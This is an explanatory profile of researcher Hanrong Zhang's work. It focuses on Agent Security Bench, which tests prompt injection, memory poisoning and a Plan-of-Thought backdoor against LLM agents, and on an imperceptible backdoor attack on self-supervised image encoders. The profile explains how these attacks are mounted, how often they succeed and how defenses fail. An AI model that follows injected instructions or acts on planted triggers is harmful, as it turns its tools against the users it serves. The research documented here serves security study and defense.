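# Hanrong Zhang: from Zhejiang University and Rutgers to research on the security of AI agents

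## Who is Hanrong Zhang, and what came before the work on AI agents?

Hanrong Zhang (张涵容) is a computer scientist who works on AI agents and their security, and has been a doctoral student at the University of Illinois Chicago since August 2025. Zhang is best known for Agent Security Bench (ASB), a test of how easily attackers can subvert AI agents and how well defenses protect them. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Hanrong Zhang, Jingyuan Huang and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Zhang, the first author, did the work while still a master's student. Zhang's earlier research dealt with faults in industrial plants, and then with hidden triggers in image models.

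### Agents and the ways to attack them

A large language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent connects the model to tools, and often to a memory, and carries out a task in several steps. For example, a company might use an agent to pay its invoices. The agent's developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every task, and a clerk types a request. The backbone model, which is the language model that does the agent's planning, then writes a plan to open the mailbox, read the new invoices, check them against the orders, and pay them. Ordinary software runs the first tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model picks the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. The agent may then store a record of what it did and look it up when it gets a similar request.

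The backbone model receives all of this as text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker adds malicious instructions to the user's request, perhaps through a template that the clerk copied from a website. An indirect prompt injection hides the instructions in what a tool returns, such as an invoice with an instruction in small print to pay a different account. Memory poisoning plants harmful records in the agent's stored memory, so a task can go wrong weeks later even though nobody tampered with that day's request or invoices. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because everything looks normal without the trigger.

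An attack on an AI agent can cause harm directly, while an attack on a model alone produces a bad answer or a wrong label, which usually does harm only if a person acts on it. According to Hanrong Zhang's CV of June 13, 2026, the motive for ASB was that agents can change the world outside the conversation by calling tools, updating memory and executing plans. Agents also have more places to attack, including the system prompt, the request, the tools and the memory. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives only limited protection, because an attacker can request an ordinary action, such as paying an invoice. The US standards institute NIST included both kinds of prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy also covers the security of AI agents as a separate topic.

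### Education

From September 2018 to June 2022 Hanrong Zhang studied for two bachelor's degrees in parallel. The CV of June 11, 2026 lists a Bachelor of Engineering in computer science and technology from Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu, supervised by Tianrui Li, and a Bachelor of Science in computer science, with first-class honors, from the University of Leeds in the United Kingdom. The CV does not mention a joint program, but the degrees very probably come from the SWJTU-Leeds Joint School in Chengdu. Students there mostly follow the Leeds syllabus in English, take additional Southwest Jiaotong courses, and graduate with a degree from each university. The school admits around 300 students a year to four degree courses, which matches one of the Leeds awards on Hanrong Zhang's homepage, for the best student out of 300 in four majors.

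Hanrong Zhang then earned a master's in computer engineering at Zhejiang University, studying from September 2022 to March 2025 under Hongwei Wang, whose research includes industrial knowledge graphs and fault diagnosis. Zhang was based at the ZJU-UIUC Joint Institute, whose American partner is the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a different university from the one in Chicago where Zhang later began a doctorate. Zhang's honors include China's National Scholarship, won once as an undergraduate and twice as a master's student, and a 2025 award as an outstanding graduate of Zhejiang Province.

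### Diagnosing faults from scarce data

Zhang's early publications came out of Hongwei Wang's group and are on topics the group studies. A few are about building knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Most are about fault diagnosis, which means working out from sensor readings what has gone wrong in a machine or plant.

Industrial plants run normally nearly all the time, so engineers have plenty of normal readings but very few of any given fault. A fault diagnosis model trained on such data tends to label readings as normal. New kinds of fault also keep turning up. Retraining the model from scratch each time takes a lot of computation, but training it only on the new fault leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which the new learning overwrites the old and the model can no longer recognize earlier faults. *Class Incremental Fault Diagnosis under Limited Fault Data*, by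 Hanrong Zhang, Yifei Yao and colleagues (2025), addresses both problems. Its model learns fault types in successive sessions, from a few readings of each, and after every session has to recognize all the types it has met so far.

The method has three parts. First, a neural network called the feature extractor turns each reading into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Contrastive training adjusts the network so that readings of the same fault get similar vectors and readings of different faults get dissimilar ones. This makes good use of scarce data, since every pair of readings provides some information.

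Knowledge distillation then protects the old learning. In general, distillation trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the feature extractor from the session before. For a reading i with vector zᵢ, each network yields a set of similarities to the other readings in the batch:

p(i, a) = exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ)

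The sum runs over all readings j other than i, and the constant τ sets how sharply the formula weights the closest matches. The training penalizes the new network when its similarities depart from the old network's. So the new network can move its vectors to make room for a new fault, but it must roughly preserve which readings resemble which. Older methods such as iCaRL, the classic system this one builds on, distill only the final class scores.

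The third part is a small, fixed-size memory of stored examples, which the model trains on again alongside the new data. Each fault's share of the memory shrinks as the number of faults grows. iCaRL fills its memory with the examples closest to the center of each class. Hanrong Zhang and colleagues noticed that most of the readings their model got wrong were far from the centers, near the borders between classes, so they chose examples from the edges. At each step they add the example that moves the average of the stored set furthest from the class's true average. Taken literally, this rule favors examples on the same side of the class, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the set as diverse. A balanced random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on equal numbers of common and rare cases, makes the final decision.

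The team tested the system on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables, and on data from a real flow facility at Cranfield University. In the main simulated test, the model learned nine faults and the normal state over five sessions, with 48 readings of each fault. Its accuracy averaged 90.23 percent over the sessions, against 68.81 percent for iCaRL, the next-best method. The model still forgot some of what it had learned, and its accuracy was down to 72.25 percent by the last session, compared with 54.02 percent for iCaRL. On the Cranfield data, the new method averaged above 99 percent, but the best existing methods were also near 98 or 99 percent.

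When the team repeated the simulated test with five other selections of faults, the averages were between 82.94 and 86.62 percent, so the original selection was the easiest of the six. Few fault-diagnosis models have public code, so the team compared its system with computer vision models, which were not designed for sensor readings. Storing examples from the edge of a class instead of the center gained about two points in the main test and three to five in the others. Choosing examples at random did far worse, at 68.44 percent in the main test. Oddly, with random examples the system did better without its balanced forest, at 80.80 percent.

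A first preprint of this work, *SCLIFD*, appeared in February 2023, with a different classifier and a different rule for the stored examples than the journal version. The journal version's reference list credits the preprint to P. Peng, H. Zhang and four others, so its first author was Peng Peng, a doctoral student at Tsinghua University. Hanrong Zhang is listed first on the journal version but shares equal credit with Yifei Yao and Zixuan Wang. Yao had earned the same two bachelor's degrees as Zhang in the same year, and later co-authored ASB.

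### The turn to security

Contrastive training also links the fault-diagnosis work to the first security paper, which is about how an attacker can corrupt a network trained this way. Hanrong Zhang worked on the paper as a research intern in Shiqing Ma's lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The CV of October 2025 lists the internship without dates, and the paper gives only the Zhejiang affiliation. A first version, *Towards Imperceptible Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, came out in May 2024. The final version, *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, appeared in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Hanrong Zhang and Zhenting Wang of Rutgers University contributed equally to it.

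Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabeled images. In the common contrastive form, the training program makes two altered copies of an image, for instance one in gray and one with shifted colors. It then adjusts a network, called an encoder, so that both copies get nearly the same vector. After millions of such comparisons, the encoder's vectors capture useful information about what an image contains. Other people can then put a small classifier on top of the encoder and train it with few labels, for example to recognize traffic signs or house numbers. But a backdoor in the encoder passes to every classifier built on it. An image with the trigger then gets the label the attacker chose, while every other image gets its usual one.

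Attackers could already do this with triggers that a person could spot in the images, such as a colored patch in a corner. For ordinary supervised learning, where every training image has a label, researchers had also built hard-to-see triggers, such as a slight warping of the image or a photo filter. Hanrong Zhang, Zhenting Wang and colleagues (2024) tried such triggers on self-supervised encoders and found that they mostly failed. Four inconspicuous triggers from earlier work had average success rates between about 11 and 29 percent, where success means that the classifier gives a triggered image the attacker's label. One of the four did reach 97.95 percent on one pairing of datasets.

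Hanrong Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of inconspicuous triggers to self-supervised training, which teaches an encoder to disregard small changes in color and appearance. An inconspicuous trigger is such a change, so the encoder ignores it too. The researchers prove that if an encoder has learned perfectly to ignore a given set of alterations, no trigger from that set can carry a backdoor. Real encoders are not perfect, but they also ignore changes that resemble the ones in training, which would explain why triggers outside the set fail. As a check, the team trained a model to distinguish images with the warping trigger from images with the routine alterations, and it could not do so reliably.

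The team therefore used an optimization procedure to search for a trigger, rather than designing one by hand. The trigger had to give an image measurably different colors from those produced by the routine alterations, yet leave the image looking the same to a person. These requirements conflict, and most of the technical work goes into balancing them.

The tests covered five image datasets and six training algorithms. Across six pairings of one dataset for training the encoder with another for the classifier, the attack succeeded on an average of 99.09 percent of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images was 73.10 percent with the backdoor and 72.96 percent without it, so a user who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack. With an encoder trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the average success rate was 98.66 percent. A strong earlier attack that used a visible patch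 had already reached 96.89 percent on the six pairings, so the main advance is concealment. The altered pictures averaged 0.976 on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. Defenses also performed poorly against the new attack. In one test of an older, visible attack, the detector Beatrix separated clean images from triggered ones with 97.5 percent accuracy. Against the new attack, its accuracy was 47.6 percent, and it detected none of the 500 triggered images.

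The seriousness of the threat depends on who the attacker is. The paper assumes an attacker who controls the encoder's training and knows which alterations went into it, such as a dishonest supplier or someone who tampers with a model before passing it on. This excludes an outsider who can only slip bad pictures into a training set, a weaker and perhaps more common kind of attacker. The paper's method clearly outperforms attacks of that weaker kind, though Hanrong Zhang and colleagues point out that the assumptions differ. Research on the weaker attacker has continued. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach and exploited random cropping, one of the routine alterations that Hanrong Zhang's team had avoided.

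Three of the co-authors, Zhenting Wang, Chenlu Zhan and Hongwei Wang, also co-wrote the preprint of *Agent Security Bench*, which appeared in October 2024, five months after the first version of the backdoor paper.

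## What was the collaboration with Yongfeng Zhang's group at Rutgers?

Hanrong Zhang made ASB with Yongfeng Zhang's research group, the WISE Lab, at Rutgers University. The group had already built AIOS, software for running many LLM agents at once, and ASB's agents run on its code. Hanrong Zhang's CV lists the role as research intern. Very little else about the internship is public.

### The internship

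The CV gives neither dates nor a place for the internship. Hanrong Zhang lists it under research experience, alongside the one at UMass Amherst, and lists the Google and Alibaba internships separately, with the months of each. The internship list on Hanrong Zhang's homepage also includes only Google and Alibaba. The ASB paper gives Zhejiang University as Hanrong Zhang's only affiliation.

Most of the work must predate October 3, 2024, when Hanrong Zhang submitted the first version of the preprint. Zhang was then two years into the master's degree in China. There is no source on whether Zhang ever worked on site in New Jersey. Either a remote internship or a short visit would fit everything above.

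No source describes how the collaboration began. Hanrong Zhang already knew Zhenting Wang and Mingyu Jin at Rutgers, who both co-wrote the backdoor paper. Jin also worked on AIOS. Either could have made the introduction.

### What AIOS does

AIOS began with *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps*, in which Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) imagined a language model replacing a computer's operating system, with agents as its apps. People would write these apps in ordinary language instead of code. Four of the six authors, including Yongfeng Zhang, then worked on the system itself, which Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) presented in *AIOS*. In its more conventional design, the language model is a shared resource, much like a processor, and ordinary software decides which agent gets to use it.

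In most agent software, each agent calls the model directly, which works well enough for a single agent. But if hundreds of agents share one model on one graphics processor (GPU), nothing checks whether the GPU has enough memory for their prompts. When memory runs out, a request fails, and the agent resends it until it gets through. The failed attempts waste time, and an agent that sends many prompts can keep all the others waiting.

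AIOS puts a layer of software called a kernel between agents and the resources they share, as an ordinary operating system does for programs. When a word processor saves a file, for instance, it makes a "system call" and the kernel writes to the disk. An agent on AIOS makes such calls to generate text, read its memory, save a file or run a tool. The kernel sorts the calls into queues, one for each kind of resource.

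A scheduler sets the order using one of two old rules. "First in, first out" handles calls in the order they arrive. "Round robin" gives each call a slice of time in turn, so a long call cannot hold up the short ones behind it.

Round robin requires stopping a model halfway through an answer and resuming it later, which the context manager makes possible. Mei and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find out whether it will rain at a flight's destination. The scheduler interrupts the model partway through its reply. The context manager saves the words so far and the state of the model's search for the next ones, and the model later resumes from there to complete the reply, "Search weather in Paris". With a commercial model that does not expose its internal probabilities, the context manager can save only the text.

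"Memory" in AIOS means an agent's history during a run, such as its exchanges with the model and the results of its tools. Each agent gets a fixed block of the computer's working memory, small enough to fit into a single prompt. Once the block is about 80 percent full, the memory manager starts moving the less-used items to disk. A separate storage manager handles those items, along with the files and databases that agents need to keep.

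When an agent calls a tool by name, the tool manager checks that the agent has supplied the right kind of inputs, then loads the tool. It also counts how many copies of each tool are running. If a tool has reached its limit, the manager skips to the next request that can go through.

Finally, an access manager assigns agents to privilege groups. An agent can read another agent's history or tool logs only if it belongs to that agent's group. The access manager also asks the user to confirm irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

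### How well AIOS works

Mei and colleagues tested AIOS on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, running up to 250 agents at once on a model that could handle only one prompt at a time. The agents came from five existing frameworks, and most of the speed tests used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In the best case, the agents completed 2.1 times as much work per second with AIOS as without it.

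In one comparison, which used a common type of agent called ReAct and the small open model Llama-3.1-8b, the whole job took 152.1 minutes without AIOS, 74.2 with its "first in, first out" scheduling and 77.3 with round robin. The average wait fell from 9.8 minutes to 3.0 and 3.2, respectively. Round robin was slightly slower overall because switching between requests takes time, but it shortened the longest waits. The slowest tenth of agents waited at least 4.2 minutes with round robin, compared with 5.0 with "first in, first out".

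So the simplest possible queue produced the entire speedup. The baseline agents had no queue and kept retrying after each crash, so anyone who already queues requests to the model should expect a much smaller benefit. The more complex parts of the system improve fairness, and perhaps stability under load. When Mei and colleagues raised the number of agents from 250 to 2,000, total time with AIOS grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and without AIOS it grew faster.

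Agents running on AIOS scored no lower on any of four standard benchmarks, and several scores rose by a point or two. ReAct agents went from 48.8 to 50.6 percent on HumanEval, and agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework went from 7.3 to 9.7 percent on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Mei and colleagues attribute the gains on programming tasks to better-structured prompts, which AIOS adds automatically, and the gains on GAIA to its checks on tool inputs and its handling of conflicts between tool calls.

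### The project since 2024

The Rutgers group has kept adding to AIOS. Rama, Mei and Yongfeng Zhang (2025), in *Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)*, presented an open-source kit for building agents on AIOS and sharing them. Shi, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *From Commands to Prompts*, built a file system that users operate by describing what they want, without remembering folder names. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, the same conference as ASB. *LiteCUA* (2025) describes an agent on AIOS that operates a computer through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The AIOS paper was accepted at COLM 2025, a conference on language models, according to the project's description on the code-sharing site GitHub (agiresearch, *AIOS*).

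Rutgers has also offered the system to companies for licensing, although the source code is public. The undated licensing page, *Large Language Model Agent Operating Systems*, lists a patent as pending.

By 2026, "agent operating system" had several meanings. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a common architecture for such systems, credits AIOS with exploring kernel-like services for agents. Other projects described as agent operating systems coordinate agents across several devices or govern what agents may do. AIOS is an early and much-cited example of one approach, but the field has not settled on that approach.

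### How ASB depends on AIOS

Hanrong Zhang and colleagues built ASB's agents on the Rutgers group's AIOS repository, so anyone who runs the benchmark is also running a version of that group's software. ASB's code includes a folder named after AIOS, and the benchmark is on GitHub under agiresearch, the organization that also hosts AIOS.

AIOS was a convenient base for the ASB benchmark, which compares 13 backbone models. AIOS gives every language model the same interface, whether the model runs locally or on a company's servers, so a researcher can swap one for another without rewriting the agent. The speed of AIOS, its main selling point, has no obvious bearing on ASB's results. But the prompts that AIOS adds can shift an agent's performance by a point or two, so agents built on other software might score somewhat differently under the same attacks.

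The two projects also address different dangers. Mei and colleagues were concerned that a badly behaved agent might hog the model or read another agent's data. ASB is mostly about agents that work normally until someone feeds them malicious text, and AIOS's protections would do little against that. If an injected instruction leads an agent to pay the wrong account, the request passes both the input check and the access check, because it has the right format and the agent has permission to make it. Asking the user to confirm would stop some attacks, such as one that deletes files, but only if the system recognizes the action as irreversible.

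Hanrong Zhang is not listed as an author on either the six-author version of the AIOS paper that the ASB paper cites or the later version, which has ten authors, all at Rutgers. Hanrong Zhang may still have contributed code to AIOS, since people often contribute to open-source projects without becoming authors of the papers about them. The published record indicates that Hanrong Zhang led a benchmark built on AIOS.

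### The eight authors

ASB has an equal number of authors from each of the two universities. The table lists Hanrong Zhang's seven co-authors in the paper's order, with their affiliations at the time. Some may have moved since.

| Co-author | Affiliation on the ASB paper | Subjects of other work | Other papers with Hanrong Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jingyuan Huang | Rutgers | | None on the CV |
| Kai Mei | Rutgers | Software for running agents; first author of AIOS | None on the CV |
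| Yifei Yao | Zhejiang | Learning from scarce industrial and medical data | Fault diagnosis (2025), biomedical data, agent skills (2026) |
| Zhenting Wang | Rutgers | Backdoors in image models | Backdoor attack (2025), agent skills (2026) |
| Chenlu Zhan | Zhejiang | Answering questions about medical images | Medical images (2023), backdoor attack (2025) |
| Hongwei Wang | Zhejiang | Fault diagnosis, knowledge graphs | Most of the Zhejiang papers, agent memory (2026) |
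| Yongfeng Zhang | Rutgers | Agents and AIOS | A 2026 preprint with dozens of authors |

There is no known public statement of who did what on ASB, but the order of names offers some clues. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and senior researchers usually come last. The last two names on ASB are the heads of the two groups, Hongwei Wang and then Yongfeng Zhang. Kai Mei, in third place, knew AIOS better than anyone else on the list and probably helped with the platform, though that is a guess from Mei's other work. Hanrong Zhang's CV lists a single first author for ASB, whereas it marks equal contribution on the backdoor paper.

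Hanrong Zhang's ties to the Zhejiang co-authors mostly predate ASB. Chenlu Zhan was one of two lead authors of a 2023 paper on medical images that Hanrong Zhang co-authored. Yifei Yao, a co-author of the fault-diagnosis paper, also worked with Zhang on a paper that applies similar methods to biomedical samples. Hongwei Wang was still publishing with Zhang in 2026, on a paper about memory for agents.

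Zhenting Wang is the Rutgers co-author who appears repeatedly. After the backdoor paper and ASB, Wang worked with Hanrong Zhang and Yao again on *CoEvoSkills*, a 2026 preprint about agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files. Of the papers on the CV, ASB is the only one that Hanrong Zhang wrote with Yongfeng Zhang, Kai Mei or Jingyuan Huang.

Hanrong Zhang and Yongfeng Zhang both appear on a 2026 preprint in rankdblp's publication listing, *Hanrong Zhang*. It is probably the survey of agent memory mentioned on Hanrong Zhang's homepage, which describes Hanrong Zhang as a core contributor. Because the preprint has dozens of authors, it is weak evidence that the two still work closely together. Wujiang Xu, one of the ten AIOS authors, is also on the preprint and co-wrote the 2026 paper on agent memory with Hanrong Zhang and Hongwei Wang.

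## What did Agent Security Bench measure, and how well has it held up?

Agent Security Bench measures how often an attacker can get an AI agent to use a tool the attacker chose. With the language models of 2024, attacks succeeded about 47 percent of the time on average, and most of the defenses it tested made little difference. The benchmark covered more kinds of attack than earlier ones, but its numbers have held up less well. In 2025 another team showed that a flaw in the test setup had inflated one of GPT-4o's results about sevenfold.

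### Ten agents and 400 attack tools

ASB has ten agents with different jobs, including a system administrator, a financial analyst, a medical adviser, an e-commerce manager and an operator of self-driving cars. Hanrong Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write five tasks for each agent, 50 in all. Each agent has two of the 20 ordinary tools. The system administrator, for example, has to find and patch outdated software. It has one tool that monitors the network and another that manages updates, and it completes the task if it uses both.

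The other 400 tools belong to the attacker. Each comes with an instruction the attacker wants the agent to carry out. Some instructions are openly destructive, such as deleting a customer database, while others look like normal work, such as correcting errors in a company's financial statements.

The tools are simulated. Each one takes no inputs and returns a fixed message that the action succeeded. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool. Hanrong Zhang and colleagues chose simulated tools because real online services change and break down, which would make the results impossible to reproduce. They left out inputs because they think filling them in tests a model's general ability, not its security.

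The tools in ASB take no inputs. This makes models easier to compare, but it also means ASB cannot test a common kind of attack, in which an agent misuses a legitimate tool. For example, ASB cannot test whether an agent would pay an invoice into the wrong account, because the agent cannot give the payment tool an account number.

The team ran the benchmark on 13 backbone models. Nine were open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mixtral families, and the other four were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

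### What the attacker can do

The attacker in ASB starts with a large advantage because the malicious tool is already in the agent's toolkit. Hanrong Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it there by uploading it to a public marketplace. Depending on the attack, the attacker can also change the user's request, the output of a tool, or the system prompt. A dishonest consultant hired to write the system prompt, for example, could tamper with it. The attacker does not know which backbone model the agent uses and cannot edit its memory directly. To poison the memory, the attacker has to corrupt an earlier task, and the agent then saves the plan from that task.

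Agent Security Bench counts 27 methods, of which 16 are attacks and 11 are defenses. Ten of the attacks are prompt injections, because the team used each of five wordings both directly and indirectly. The simplest wording contains only the attacker's instruction, and the most elaborate also includes a false claim that the user's task is finished. The other six attacks are memory poisoning, the Plan-of-Thought backdoor and four combinations of attacks. The 11 defenses come from eight techniques, three of which are counted twice because the team used them against two kinds of attack.

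Agent Security Bench introduced the Plan-of-Thought backdoor, which builds on BadChain, an earlier attack that corrupts examples of a model's step-by-step reasoning. System prompts often contain example plans for the model to imitate, and the attacker corrupts some of these. In a corrupted example, the request contains a trigger phrase, and the plan responds to it with an extra step that calls the attacker's tool. The model learns this pattern from the examples, without retraining, and adds the same step to its new plan when a later request contains the phrase. The attack is demanding because someone has to tamper with the system prompt and also get the trigger into a later request.

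### How often the attacks succeeded

The table gives the average attack success rate for each kind of attack, with the lowest and highest results among the 13 models.

| Attack | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 84.30% | 40.75% (Llama 3 8B) | 100.00% (Gemma 2 27B) |
| Direct prompt injection | 72.68% | 25.20% (Llama 3 8B) | 98.40% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Plan-of-Thought backdoor | 42.12% | 4.75% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 100.00% (GPT-4o) |
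| Indirect prompt injection | 27.55% | 4.80% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 62.45% (GPT-4o) |
| Memory poisoning | 7.92% | 1.85% (Llama 3 70B) | 25.65% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The often-quoted success rate of 84.30 percent is for mixed attacks only, which combine direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning. The average over all five rows of the results table is 46.91 percent. The mixed attacks all used the most elaborate wording, and direct injection with that wording succeeded 78.38 percent of the time by itself. Adding the other two attacks therefore raised the success rate by only about six points, less than one would infer from the table.

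Direct injection worked far better than indirect injection, probably because an instruction in the user's own request looks legitimate. But indirect injection may be the bigger threat in practice, since the attacker only needs to send an invoice or publish a web page that the agent will read.

The backdoor worked every time on GPT-4o and was hard to notice, because the corrupted agent still completed 77.75 percent of its tasks when the trigger was absent, compared with 79.00 percent for a clean agent. Hanrong Zhang and colleagues suggest that more advanced models may be more susceptible to backdoors, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, since the backdoor worked on it only 17.50 percent of the time.

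The low figure for memory poisoning is not very reassuring. The attack works only if the agent saves a bad plan, retrieves it for a later task, and then copies it, so a failure at any of these steps lowers the rate. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied newer systems that keep their memory in text files, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its memory files, but harmful text already in the files could affect the current session and later ones. The setup differs too much from ASB's to compare the rates, but the results suggest that much of the protection comes from keeping bad records out.

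### Why low attack success can mean incompetence

An agent that cannot use tools properly is hard to hijack. ASB therefore has a combined score, Net Resilient Performance, which multiplies task success without attack by one minus the attack success rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task when nobody attacked it, and attacks on it succeeded 56.44 percent of the time on average:

100% × (1 − 0.5644) = 43.56%

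This was the best score of the 13. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest average attack success, 19.01 percent, but it completed no tasks at all:

0% × (1 − 0.1901) = 0%

Mixtral would look like the safest choice if judged by attack success alone, even though it is useless as an agent. The WASP paper, which presents a test of web-browsing agents, describes the same pattern as "security by incompetence", according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026).

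Some weak agents are still vulnerable, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 8 percent of its tasks, but 98.40 percent of direct injections against it succeeded. The injected instructions are probably easier for the agent to follow than the tasks, because they name the tool to use, while a task requires the agent to work out which tools it needs.

Net Resilient Performance counts task success only when the agent is not under attack, so it does not show whether the agent still finishes the user's job during an attack. It also gives all five kinds of attack equal weight. A company whose agent has no memory would do better to recalculate the score using only the attacks its agent faces.

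Hanrong Zhang and colleagues also argue that vulnerability first rises and then falls as models improve, because better models follow instructions more reliably, including the attacker's, but the best ones refuse more often. The evidence for the fall is weak. GPT-4o refused 20.05 percent of direct injections and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3.00 percent, but that difference accounts for less than half of the 38-point gap in attack success between them. Across all attacks, GPT-4o was the second most vulnerable of the 13 models.

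### What the authors concluded about defenses

The most effective defense against direct injection was to have a language model rewrite each request to make it safe and relevant to the task. This cut average attack success from 78.38 to 44.45 percent, while simple paraphrasing cut it to 56.87 percent. Delimiters, which are markers placed around the user's request, did not help; the rate with them was 79.08 percent. But rewriting raised attack success on GPT-4o from 55.50 to 60.20 percent, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 50.00 to 29.70 percent.

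The other attacks were also hard to stop. None of the three defenses against indirect injection lowered its success rate by much more than three percentage points. Paraphrasing reduced the backdoor attack's success rate to 29.06 percent. Shuffling the steps in the example plans raised that rate slightly on average, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it from 17.50 to 93.50 percent. Language models used to detect poisoned memories missed about two-thirds of them and wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean ones.

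The eight authors concluded that existing defenses are inadequate. They proposed that future ones check whether a request makes sense in context, whether a tool's output is relevant to the task, and whether each step of a plan serves the user's goal. They warned that the delay from these checks could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

Agent Security Bench also advises against choosing an agent's backbone model by its leaderboard rank. Most of the 13 models completed a smaller share of ASB's tasks than their scores on a public leaderboard would suggest. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is loose because the two scales measure different things. ASB also requires plans in an exact format, which may explain some of the oddest results, such as Qwen2 72B completing 4.00 percent of its tasks while the much smaller Qwen2 7B completed 9.75 percent. These are joint views, and the paper attributes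 none of them to Hanrong Zhang in particular.

### The main criticism

A year later, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a defense much like one proposed in ASB. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, they put a filter between the agent and its tools. The filter is a language model that receives the user's task and a tool's output, removes any instruction unrelated to the task, and passes on the rest.

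On ASB, the filter cut the success of indirect injections against GPT-4o from 68.75 percent (67.50 percent in the team's detailed results) to 16.33 percent. It also lowered task success without an attack from 72.83 to 64.25 percent. ASB's own defenses again had very little effect, with none bringing attack success below 66 percent.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to "attack" tools that do harmless things. There is no obvious reason for a filter to remove a suggestion to review some accounts, but an agent that follows the suggestion still counts as compromised in ASB. Arguably it should, because the user never asked for the review. But this means that ASB measures how often an attacker can steer an agent, not how much harm results.

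Bhagwatkar and colleagues' most serious objection is that ASB gives the agent the attacker's tool, whereas a real attacker would have to persuade the agent to select it. The agent plans its work in steps and selects tools for each step. ASB's code then adds the attacker's tool to every step, even if the agent did not select it. In one example, a financial analyst agent planned to use its two ordinary tools to assess an investment, and the benchmark added a tool for loan fraud to both steps.

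When they removed this feature and let GPT-4o select its own tools, attack success fell from 67.50 to 9.25 percent. It fell from 62.58 to 52.92 percent with Llama 3.3 70B, and from 13.92 to 10.75 percent with Qwen3 8B. The flaw therefore explains most of GPT-4o's apparent weakness but little of the other two models'. At one point the team writes that adding the tool effectively forces an attack to succeed. This overstates the problem, because some attacks still failed with the tool added, so the agent must still be deciding whether to call it.

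Bhagwatkar and colleagues also object to the way ASB scores ordinary tasks. Because the tools return fixed sentences, the benchmark can check only which tools the agent called. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score without attack, but the team reports that it called every available tool at every step. It would therefore also call the attacker's tool, with or without an injected instruction. They add that ASB gives full marks to an agent that uses the right tools in the wrong order, although the ASB paper says that each tool must be called at the appropriate step.

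The team's own results are inconsistent with another complaint, that ASB gives an agent no credit for its task once it has called an attack tool. Under attack, Llama 3.3 70B called the attacker's tool in 62.58 percent of cases and still received credit for 96.42 percent of its tasks, so it must have received credit in some cases where it called the tool.

The team released a corrected version of the benchmark and recommends that researchers stop using ASB's numbers in security evaluations, citing the missing inputs and the unnatural way agents get their tools. The GPT-4o result alone is a good reason to follow that advice for indirect injection. But the team tested no other kind of attack on ASB, so it is unknown how far the same flaw affects the figures for direct injection, mixed attacks or the backdoor.

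ASB's attacks are also fixed texts, and a defense that stops them may fail against an attacker who adapts the wording. Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed this with their own filter on part of AgentDojo, another benchmark of prompt injection. The filter stopped all the standard attacks. The team then disguised the injected instructions as routine information and had a language model repeatedly revise the attacks that failed, and 30 percent got through.

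### ASB among other benchmarks

Researchers have continued to use ASB despite these problems. Li and colleagues, who surveyed 40 agent safety benchmarks, report that a 2025 project called SafeAgents used ASB as one of four benchmarks for testing multi-agent systems. They describe ASB as the most comprehensive framework for attacks and defenses. Two earlier and widely used benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test only indirect injection.

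Many of ASB's simplifications are common. Li and colleagues find that 34 of 40 benchmarks run agents in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and only five use more realistic conditions. They also find that more realistic benchmarks tend to report more unsafe behavior, so simplified tests do not always exaggerate the danger the way ASB did with GPT-4o.

The ASB paper used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest model that Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran on ASB, Qwen3 8B, came out in 2025. Neither set of results shows how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

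A model's rank on one safety benchmark may also be a poor predictor of its rank on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings do not agree at all and 1 when they are identical. They got 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement beyond chance (p = 0.94). Some disagreement is to be expected, because the four benchmarks test different things, from obeying harmful requests to breaking rules under pressure to meet a target. ASB was not one of the four, and it is not known whether its ranking would match any of theirs.

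## What has Hanrong Zhang worked on since, and in what role?

Since ASB, Hanrong Zhang has worked mostly on making agents more capable, first as an intern at Alibaba and then as a doctoral student in Chicago. Zhang's main 2026 papers are about agents that write their own skills and agents with better memories, and none is about attacks.

### Roles since May 2025

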